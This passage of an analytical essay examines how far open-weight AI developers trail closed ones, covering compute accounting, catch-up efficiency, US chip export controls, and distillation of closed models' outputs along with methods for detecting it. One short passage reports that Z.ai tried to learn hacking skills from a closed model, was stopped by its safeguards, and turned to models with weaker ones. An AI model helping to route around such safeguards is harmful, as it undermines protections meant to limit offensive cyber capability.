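With a G of 50 and a four-month lag, open developers still look 2.7 times as efficient as closed ones. But the choice of lag matters as much as the choice of G. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, have been seven months behind American models on average since 2023. With a seven-month lag, open and closed developers look equally efficient. With a nine-month lag, which is roughly the lag on private benchmarks, closed developers look almost twice as efficient.

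The estimate of G could itself be far off. One of Ho's estimates assumed that every lab's software was equally good at any one time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this is false and that the true rate of improvement might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Ho also observes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. If that continues, G is closer to 10 than to 50, and the open developers' apparent advantage grows.

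The equation also treats efficiency as a fixed property of a developer, although some methods save more compute in larger runs. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, modern Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs, an older architecture, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If frontier methods behave like this, a developer with a tenth of the compute would get less from the same knowledge. M₁/M₀ would then be above 1 even if neither side had secrets, which would make a ratio of 0.23 harder to believe.

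### Why open developers look so efficient

The compute ratio may be wrong. With a G of 50 and a four-month lag, the two sides would be equally efficient if closed developers had 3.7 times as much compute instead of 10. An error of that size is well within the uncertainty about closed models such as GPT-5. Open developers' resources are also unclear. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Chinese companies can legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries. Rented chips affect estimates of a company's whole budget, which are the source of some of the tenfold figures, but not estimates of a training run based on parameter and token counts.

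Some of the open developers' capability may also come from training on a stronger model's outputs, which raises M₀ without giving them the knowledge to build that model.

Developers may also have optimised for the tests. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Nathan Lambert judges that Chinese open-weight labs focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed labs do, and that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag is almost twice as long on private benchmarks. Doubling the lag squares G^L, so at a G of 50, lengthening the lag from four months to eight raises the efficiency ratio from 0.37 to 1.4.

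Finally, following may cost less than leading. A follower knows which capability to aim for, can skip some of the leader's failures, and may be able to buy the leader's data at a discount. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* repeats industry gossip that a frontier lab might pay about $10 million for a set of labelled data with one or two months of exclusivity, after which other labs can buy part of it for $1–2 million. Such savings are real, but they depend on another lab having gone first.

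None of these explanations has to account for the whole result. If the true compute ratio were 5 and the true lag six months, closed developers would be 1.4 times as efficient at a G of 50. The identity therefore gives little reason to think that open developers know more. It is more useful for limiting how large the closed developers' net advantage can be. If they were ten times as efficient and had ten times the compute, open-weight models would be about 14 months behind at the same G, and no current estimate of the lag for the leading open-weight models is that long. A closed developer could still have secrets that make training ten times as efficient if its open rivals made up the difference by borrowing.

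### Is catching up faster than leading?

Researchers disagree about how much less compute it takes to match an existing capability than to reach it first. Catch-up efficiency measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier efficiency measures how much the leading developers gain from better methods at their own scale. Catch-up efficiency is easier to observe because someone eventually trains a model that matches an earlier one with less compute. Measuring frontier efficiency would require training a model with old methods and today's compute, which nobody does.

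Three estimates of efficiency growth described earlier put it at three- to fourfold a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher figure for catch-up in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis' index, MIRI identified the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median rate across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, MIRI settled on 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

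The analysis includes a check on two Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better with about a tenth of the training compute. That is close to the 60-fold rate, but the newer model also reasons at length before answering, so it needs less training compute partly because it uses more compute to answer each question.

The rates for individual scores vary widely. The compute needed to reach a score of 50 fell by a factor of 2 a year, while the compute needed to reach 45 fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. The estimate for 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. Nobody discovered a tenfold improvement in that week, so the drop probably reflects Grok 3's inefficiency rather than progress.

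A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result. Rerunning the analysis without them lowered the weighted average to 44-fold a year and left the median at 16-fold. The critic accepted the correction but still considered the method unreliable, because the results vary widely and depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much. The critic also thought the figures were too high as a measure of catch-up, partly because later models are more likely to be optimised for benchmarks and to use more compute when answering. The two sides still made similar forecasts. MIRI predicted that after a year the most efficient model would need a 20th as much compute to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and the critic predicted about a 13th. They agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catch-up.

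Even fast catch-up can't fully explain the result of the accounting identity. An open model that is four months behind matches a closed model from four months ago, when closed developers' compute was smaller by a factor of 5^(1/3), or 1.7. The open developer therefore used about a sixth of the compute of the model it matched, rather than a tenth, so catch-up would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of 5.8. Four months of catch-up cuts it by a factor of 2.7 at a rate of 20-fold a year, and by 3.9 at 60-fold. A factor of 5.8 would take a rate of 200-fold a year, the top of MIRI's interval.

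Catch-up rates already include the effects of training on other models' outputs and optimising for benchmarks, so an analyst can't count those as additional explanations. Catch-up rates also don't belong in G, which describes the frontier. If frontier efficiency grows three- or fourfold a year, G is 15 to 20, and the ratio at a four-month lag is about 0.25.

### Three routes for developers with less compute

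Whether open developers can keep this up depends on how they do it. In the essay on "compute-poor" developers, which have about a tenth of the frontier's compute, Ho considers three routes: inventing better methods, copying the frontier's methods, and using the frontier's models to improve their own. A route closes the gap only if it helps these developers more than it helps those with more compute, since equal gains would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

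Ho thinks richer companies probably have the advantage in invention, noting that modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Companies with more compute can run more experiments and attract talent with higher pay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living. Scarce compute also encourages invention. DeepSeek created GRPO and a more efficient form of attention, and a small developer can try ideas that would be too risky in a much larger run.

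Copying lets a follower skip some research, but it still has to train a new model while the leader moves ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them most of the research. Copying also goes both ways, since frontier companies read open developers' papers and researchers move between the two groups. To gauge the size of such spillovers, Ho cites an economics study in which a 10 per cent rise in research spending by firms working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 or 3 per cent. That figure isn't directly comparable, but it doesn't suggest a spillover large enough to replace nine-tenths of a compute budget.

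Of the three routes, only training on a stronger model's outputs clearly favours followers, and Ho guesses that it narrows the gap several-fold. Epoch AI concludes that developers with less compute probably can't make up a tenfold disadvantage, though Ho doesn't rule it out.

The accounting identity is consistent with this. Open developers would need to be ten times as efficient to make up the disadvantage completely and reduce the lag to zero. A ratio of 0.23 means they have made up a factor of 4.4 and are still behind by a factor of 2.3 in effective compute.

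The lag has stayed fairly stable, which is harder to reconcile with Ho's position. Interconnects puts the lag at about six months, and Lambert finds it surprising that the closed labs' lead did not grow, given how much more they spend on training and research. Ho answers that the overall compute gap probably hasn't changed much either. Ho admits this is a weak guess, because there is little data on companies' total budgets and the gap in training compute alone has grown somewhat. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

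### What 36 innovations cost

Another objection is that inventing a method might not take much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this by cataloguing 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total compute for its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

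About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with no more than eight H100 chips. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total on a single machine, roughly an 80,000th of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no arithmetic, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be checked without training a full model. Some of these still required many chips. The ZeRO paper, which introduced a technique for splitting a model's training across machines, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

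Among the innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the invention of new algorithms in rival countries. The catalogue supports this for first discoveries, but it leaves out much of what a frontier developer pays for. It covers only successful experiments that researchers reported, and usually only the first paper on each idea, not later tests at larger scale. It also excludes closed developers' inventions and all of post-training. Experiments can take up most of a company's compute even if discoveries need little, because researchers can come up with a promising idea on eight chips but need far more to find out which of a hundred such ideas still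 work in a frontier-sized run. Closed developers do not publish the results of those large tests.

### Chip controls as a natural experiment

Chip controls can help test these arguments because they reduce a developer's compute without directly changing what it knows. If compute causes most of the lag, tighter controls should lengthen it.

The first few years of American chip export controls didn't produce a clear result. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, while Meta used 30.8 million on the better H100 to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was no better than DeepSeek-V3. But the lag of a country's best model is a poor measure of its chip shortage. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment, since a company with few production lines can still make one flagship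 product but can't make many or sell them widely. Moonshot AI had this problem in July 2026, when it suspended new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to serve them (Shen, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, 2026).

The controls also left a large gap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that China's leading AI developers have never used mainly Chinese-made chips. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), Nvidia chips in overseas data centres were reportedly crucial to developing Kimi K3.

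A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this remote access. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 750 H100s by Cornelißen's figures. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones, and that data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence.

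That many chips would be more than enough for most of the experiments in Barnett's catalogue. In 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40 per cent of the estimated compute for Kimi K2.5. The rule should therefore do little to stop Chinese researchers from inventing methods. It will mainly affect large training runs and tests at scale.

The accounting identity roughly predicts that if a developer's compute falls by half and its efficiency stays the same, its lag should grow by log 2 / log G years, which is about two months at a G of 50 and just over three at a G of 12. Moonshot thinks the delay could be larger if it loses overseas computing power entirely. The interval between its major releases could then grow from six months to a year or longer, according to people familiar with the company's thinking cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs,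 distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A longer interval between releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if every new model were as close to the frontier at launch as the last. If each model were three months behind at launch and nothing else came out in between, the average lag would be six months with a six-month interval and nine months with a twelve-month interval.

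If Moonshot is right, compute seriously constrains it, but this expectation comes from unnamed sources and has not been measured. The rule's effects will also be hard to isolate because OpenAI and Anthropic have been making it harder for other developers to train on their models' outputs at the same time. The Business Times reports that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, and that these safeguards partly caused the delay. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Developers are also adapting. Moonshot has started training on outputs from Google's and Meta's models instead, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Z.ai has released a smaller model with a new design that it says performs like one three or four times the size.

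American open-weight developers could serve as a comparison group because the chip rule doesn't restrict them. If the lag grows for Moonshot and Z.ai but not for Amazon and Nvidia, the likely cause is compute or the loss of access to closed models' outputs. But access to chips alone doesn't put a developer at the front. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses, yet its best open-weight model was already six months behind in December 2026, twice as far as Moonshot's.

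## Open models trained on closed models' outputs

Open developers seem to achieve a surprising amount with limited computing power, and one likely reason is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Distillation makes lags and capability residuals understate the knowledge gap, because the open developer's results partly reflect borrowed know-how. The size of the error depends on how much distillation improves a model.

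### Copying probabilities and copying text

Before it writes each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Distillation in the strict sense, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, trains one model (the student) to match the probabilities of another (the teacher). If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training minimises

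−Σ p(v) × log q(v)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

In the common form, the teacher writes an answer and the student learns to predict it token by token. Training minimises −log q(y), where y is the token the teacher produced. This loss, averaged over many samples of the teacher's text, equals the strict formula, so both forms push the student towards the same target. But each token of text gives the student much less information than the strict form does. If the teacher would continue a sentence with "rise" 60 per cent of the time, "increase" 30 per cent and "climb" 10 per cent, the strict form gives the student all three numbers at once, while the common form gives it only one word per sample, so it needs many samples to learn the proportions.

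Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that developers of closed models don't give customers the probabilities that the strict form of distillation requires. The common form needs only text, which any chat window or API returns. Developers also use closed models less directly, to clean data, write practice tasks or grade another model's answers.

Companies with closed models now hide or summarise the models' reasoning, which withholds some of the text useful for training other models. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much this matters by training a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on outputs from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Summaries of the reasoning helped the model less than the full reasoning did, and final answers alone were generally less useful than summaries.

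### How borrowing hides a gap

In the invented example from the first section, compute accounts for 10 points of the 16-point difference between a closed model and an open one, and knowledge accounts for 6. If the open developer then trains on the closed model's answers and gains 5 points, the difference shrinks to 11. An analyst who still attributes 10 points to compute will estimate the knowledge gap at 1 point, even though the open developer knows no more than before about how to build the closed model.

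At that example's pace of two points a month, the lag also shrinks, from eight months to five and a half.

### How much a student gains

The gains in *The Distillation Game* depend heavily on the test. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the student scored 0.8 per cent before training, 3.4 per cent after training on questions and answers, and between 52 and 55 per cent after training on the closed models' reasoning. On the harder problems in MATH, training on questions and answers alone raised its score from 1 to 11 per cent, and the reasoning added only another 1 to 5 points. Part of the GSM8K gain probably came from learning how to set out a solution, since the student started near zero.

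DeepSeek provided a larger test when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compares these models' scores with R1's on MATH, AIME (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
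| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored close to R1, but it uses nearly as many parameters per token. The smallest scored 86 per cent as high as R1 on MATH but only 36 per cent as high on AIME. On GPQA, where guessing earns 25 per cent, its margin over chance was less than a fifth of R1's.

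These scores don't measure the gain from distillation, because the table has no results for the same Qwen models without training on R1's outputs. Epoch AI estimated the gain by comparing the distilled models' pre-training compute with what other models need to reach the same scores. The distilled models needed several times less on GPQA and orders of magnitude less on MATH. A developer that wants to do well on one kind of problem can therefore save far more compute than one that wants broad ability.

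DeepSeek's training set contained about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the student models as fine-tuned on text, which fits a dataset of written examples better than Epoch AI's description of the method as probability matching. If Epoch AI's description were right, the method would be a poor guide to what outsiders can do with a closed model.

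According to Epoch AI, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Because the models were the same size, this took about a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of the Olmo 3 recipe, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on what distillation contributed. The bound holds if the other changes did no harm and the rival models had not gained from distillation themselves. If the rivals were also trained on stronger models' outputs, the full benefit of distillation could exceed sixfold.

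OpenAI's "mini" models also give a rough idea of how much distillation helps. Their speed suggests that they have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, but mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. From this mixture of evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a developer's compute several times more effective across a broad range of tasks.

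Even a threefold efficiency gain from distillation, the low end of "several", would change the earlier results. Closed developers appeared 0.37 times as efficient as open ones, assuming a four-month lag, a tenfold compute gap and 50-fold annual growth in closed developers' effective compute. Removing the gain from distillation would raise that ratio to 1.1 and lengthen the lag to about seven and a half months, or to more than nine if effective compute grows only 12-fold a year.

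Interconnects doubts that the effect is so large. It reports many cases in which training on a particular teacher model's outputs made the student model worse, and it does not consider distillation crucial to Chinese developers' post-training. A threefold gain is a plausible assumption, but nobody has measured the gain for a leading open-weight model.

### The accusations of 2026

The best-known claims about the scale of this practice come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the matter. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models, in breach of its terms. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had sought reasoning, graded answers and politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions, while Moonshot had concentrated on tool use, coding, data analysis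 and vision, and MiniMax on coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, it said, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic didn't say how many tokens the exchanges contained. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion for Moonshot and MiniMax together. Epoch AI used the lower figure and a rounded count of exchanges to estimate 100 billion for MiniMax. The Olmo 3 team's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Interconnects considers a set ten times larger quite reasonable. That much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training.

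Interconnects considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. At the same length, they would contain 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, close to the amount DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models. But many were probably grading tasks, which provide less text worth imitating.

The accusations grew through the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, named seven Chinese developers and gave much higher counts.

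| Company | Reported in February | Reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
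| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

DeepSeek's two-week total was 80 times the number Interconnects had dismissed. Anthropic also said Alibaba had used the material to help train three generations of Qwen.

These counts are hard to interpret. In an earlier letter to two US senators, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The periods overlap, yet the later figure is five times higher. Alibaba's use may have surged in the summer, or Anthropic may have found traffic it had missed. Not every exchange became a training example, either. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. All the totals come from Anthropic's own records, so outsiders can't check them.

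Anthropic adds that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these companies collected were enough to produce a significant improvement. This is the most relevant evidence anyone has offered on the size of the effect, but Anthropic gave no scores.

The US government went further than Anthropic. In July, the White House said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six developers and called distillation the core of the developers' strategy (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

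China's government rejected the accusations. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson said the accusations lacked actual evidence and many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson also pointed out how soon Chinese models had followed American ones. After the September advisory, the Chinese embassy dismissed the claims, and the six companies didn't immediately respond to the Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*.

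The timing is some evidence against the White House claim about Fable. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim either, since the only attempt to distill Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up. But neither point rules out a contribution from older Claude models.

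Developers' own papers leave little doubt that training on closed models' outputs, known as distillation, is common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples and trained a Qwen model on them. The review cites a US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

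After OpenAI and Anthropic cracked down on distillation, many Chinese developers switched to distilling Gemini, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing all access to closed models would be a temporary setback and hurt small independent developers more than large technology companies.

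### Leaving out the suspected models

The simplest correction is to recalculate the lag without models that may have learned from closed ones. For example, replacing Kimi K3.1 Pro with Amazon's Ergo increases the December 2026 lag from three months to six.

That difference is a poor estimate of what distillation contributed. Most of the leading open-weight developers have been accused of distillation, so excluding them removes the strongest models and would increase the lag even if distillation had not helped them. Amazon also differs from Moonshot in staff, strategy and data. A model whose developer has not been accused may still have been trained on a closed model's outputs.

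ByteDance might be a better comparison with other Chinese developers. Its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro was inefficient for its size, as one would expect if rivals were distilling other models and ByteDance was not. But this is a guess about one model, and ByteDance has far more money and data than Moonshot.

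### Comparing tasks

Another method includes all the models and compares their performance on tasks that distillation transfers well and tasks that it transfers badly. If distillation explains much of open developers' progress, their models should lag further on the tasks it transfers badly. Results roughly fit this prediction. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) finds open-weight models close to closed ones on established coding and mathematics tests but very far behind on less familiar tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2.

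Hacking is a useful case because some closed developers restrict what their models will do. Anthropic says its safeguards caused Z.ai to abandon an attempt to learn hacking skills from Fable. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, about twice the lag of the best open-weight model on a general index. However, Z.ai turned to other closed models with weaker safeguards, and hacking requires long, many-step work, which open models do badly for other reasons.

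The comparison also needs tasks that distillation doesn't affect, and there may be none. In Anthropic's research, distilled models gained abilities in biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. A student that learns to reason better will improve on many tasks that its teacher never demonstrated. If distillation also improves performance on the supposedly unaffected tasks, the comparison understates its effect.

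### Models with named teachers

Fully open developers usually say which models wrote parts of their training data. A researcher can therefore remove the examples one of those models wrote, or replace them with another model's, then train again and measure the change directly. Researchers can't do this with Kimi or Qwen, because their developers keep their training data private.

Knowing which model was the teacher also lets a researcher check whether the student depends on unpublished methods. It does if the teacher is closed, as with OLMo 2, which learned from responses by OpenAI's GPT-4o. An open-weight teacher may have learned from a closed model itself, so its student may depend on unpublished methods indirectly. If the teacher is fully open, all the methods behind the student are public.

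Results from these recipes may not carry over to the leading open-weight developers. Lambert reports that fully open teams have found it very hard to get any benefit from the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. A company that has learned to use Claude's outputs well would gain more from them than an academic team that hasn't.

### Looking for traces of a teacher

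Some researchers try to detect distillation from the finished model. Rawat and colleagues ask several possible teachers the same questions, then measure how probable the student finds each answer. On its own, this works badly, because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict. The team therefore compares the student with an earlier version of the same model. If ℓ is the average of −log q over the tokens of an answer, the score for a teacher is

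ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student)

A high score means the student has moved towards that teacher's way of writing. In tests on 19 students the team had trained, the score picked the right teacher out of four almost every time. Without the earlier version, the same measure got every case wrong for two of the three teachers. For Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the method pointed to DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher.

An outsider may not have a suitable earlier version or access to the probabilities. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only text. It replaces each word with its part of speech, counts sequences of three to five parts of speech, and looks for the candidate teacher whose patterns are unusually close to the student's. The paper tests the method on 12 models that other developers had built from R1's students,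 mostly through further reinforcement learning. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12, on both mathematics and ordinary conversation.

These tests have become good at showing that distillation happened, but correcting an estimate of the gap requires knowing how much distillation narrowed it, in points or months. A student can pick up a teacher's phrasing without much of its ability, and a developer could rewrite the examples to remove the phrasing but keep the ability. Jang and colleagues also warn that finding no match means only that the evidence favours none of the candidates tested.

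*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) comes closer to measuring an amount by tracing individual steps of a student's reasoning to its teacher. This partly identifies how much the teacher contributed, but different teachers influence students in different ways, and a sentence and the skill behind it don't always come from the same source. Closed developers could make detection easier. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, describe a way to choose a model's words so that any student trained on them carries a detectable mark, with little loss of quality. This would help only with future models.

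### Is distillation public knowledge?

One could object that these corrections are unnecessary because distillation methods are public. On this view, a developer that uses distillation is using public knowledge, and its model's scores show what public knowledge can achieve.

The method is public, but it works only if somebody has already built the teacher. A team with a frontier budget and no closed model to query would have to discover for itself how to produce the ability. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers similarly warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs. *Distillation Scaling Laws* shows that a student can sometimes overtake its teacher. Interconnects notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, partly because it had learned from Opus so well, but in that case the student's developer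 also knew how to build the teacher.

The objection is right for some purposes. A company that wants to know how long its lead will last should count everything its rivals can do, including what they achieve through distillation. The objection is also partly right about fully open models. Under the definition of the knowledge gap, a team can use published datasets, some of which contain closed models' answers. A team using only public information could therefore match OLMo 2's performance, even though the method behind GPT-4o is not public. Choosing teacher models, questions and answers well also takes real knowledge, some of which open developers have worked out for themselves.

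### What distillation cannot replace

Distillation helps most early in post-training, when a model first learns to reason or use tools by imitation. It is especially useful when a developer enters a new field and has no examples of its own. Lambert estimates that a typical fine-tuning set has about a million questions with good answers, and says that finding the questions is now often harder than getting the answers.

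Reinforcement learning comes next, and a teacher's text can't replace it because the model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts uses most of the compute in this stage. The developer also needs realistic practice environments, reliable ways to score results, and software that can run many attempts at once. A closed model can help with grading, but Lambert thinks it won't help much because its judgements are too messy and the strongest models are too expensive.

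As reinforcement learning has grown, imitation has accounted for a smaller share of a model's performance, and Lambert expects that share to keep falling. Distillation therefore probably distorts estimates of the gap most in 2025 and early 2026, when developers were first teaching their models to reason and use tools, and on narrow tests that a few billion tokens of good examples can cover. Strong performance on long, varied tasks is better evidence that an open-weight model's developer knows how to run large-scale reinforcement learning, even if another model wrote the first training examples.

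## Ablation studies of fully open recipes

Fully open releases let anyone retrain a model with one component of its recipe removed. To estimate the knowledge gap, a researcher could use these ablations to measure how much each public component contributes to performance, then add up the contributions. Any part of a closed model's performance that this total doesn't explain could come from undisclosed knowledge.

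Nobody has done a frontier-scale training run using only public knowledge, so this sum serves as a substitute. It has to cover components spread over many papers and datasets.

### Components that interact

In the invented benchmark from the first section, the best public recipe scores 60 with 10²⁵ FLOP and a closed model scores 66, so undisclosed knowledge is worth 6 points. Suppose an old recipe scores 50 with the same compute, and the public recipe adds a data filter and a new optimizer to it. The filter alone raises the score to 53 and the optimizer alone to 52, but together they raise it to 60 because each works better with the other.

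| Order of removal | Filter appears to be worth | Optimizer appears to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Filter first (60 → 52 → 50) | 8 | 2 |
| Optimizer first (60 → 53 → 50) | 3 | 7 |

Most ablation studies remove one component at a time from the complete recipe. Here that would give 8 points for the filter and 7 for the optimizer, a total of 15, although the two together add only 10. Because the closed model is 16 points ahead of the old recipe, secrets would seem to account for only 1 point. A researcher who instead added each component separately to the old recipe would measure 3 and 2, and conclude that secrets were worth 11. If the components' benefits overlapped instead of reinforcing each other, removing components one at a time would overstate the value of secrets, and adding them separately would understate it.

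Averaging over both orders, as in the Shapley decomposition of developers' scores, gives 5.5 and 4.5, which add up to the right total. But this method requires a training run for every combination of components, which means four runs for two components and more than a million for twenty.

### Data against model design

A 2026 experiment compared progress in data with progress in model design. The researchers chose one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then paired every recipe with every dataset. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and differ in architecture, optimizer and training settings. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is a far larger web collection filtered by a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model.

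The researchers trained combinations of the two at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each budget. They used the same tokenizer throughout. Prediction errors on different datasets aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, and six years of better model design reduced it 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement seemed largely independent. At a slightly smaller budget, a formula that added a model effect and a data effect explained 88 per cent of the variance in scores across the grid of model and data combinations. The other 12 per cent includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated because each combination had only one training run.

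Even so, multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would overstate public progress about threefold. Their product is 44, but when the researchers compared the newest recipe and data with the oldest, the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

The ranking of datasets also depends on the choice of tests. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the tests cover little of that material. Coding tests could have produced a different ranking.

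The joint gain is much lower than the usual estimate of about threefold a year, which would compound to more than 700-fold over the same period. The researchers give several reasons:

- Some improvements pay off only in larger models or with longer texts than they used.
- Methods that make a finished model cheaper to run don't count as savings in training compute, and the experiment left out better ways of splitting text into tokens.
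- Their choice for each year may not have been the best recipe or dataset available.
- They did not test synthetic data, expert-written data or most other new sources. Most of the datasets are different selections from the same web scrape.

They also argue that compute savings understate the value of model research, because much of that research went into making very large training runs possible. Data quality may matter less at the frontier, because large models have the capacity to absorb much more poor text than small ones, and a developer that filters too strictly has to train on the same pages many times.

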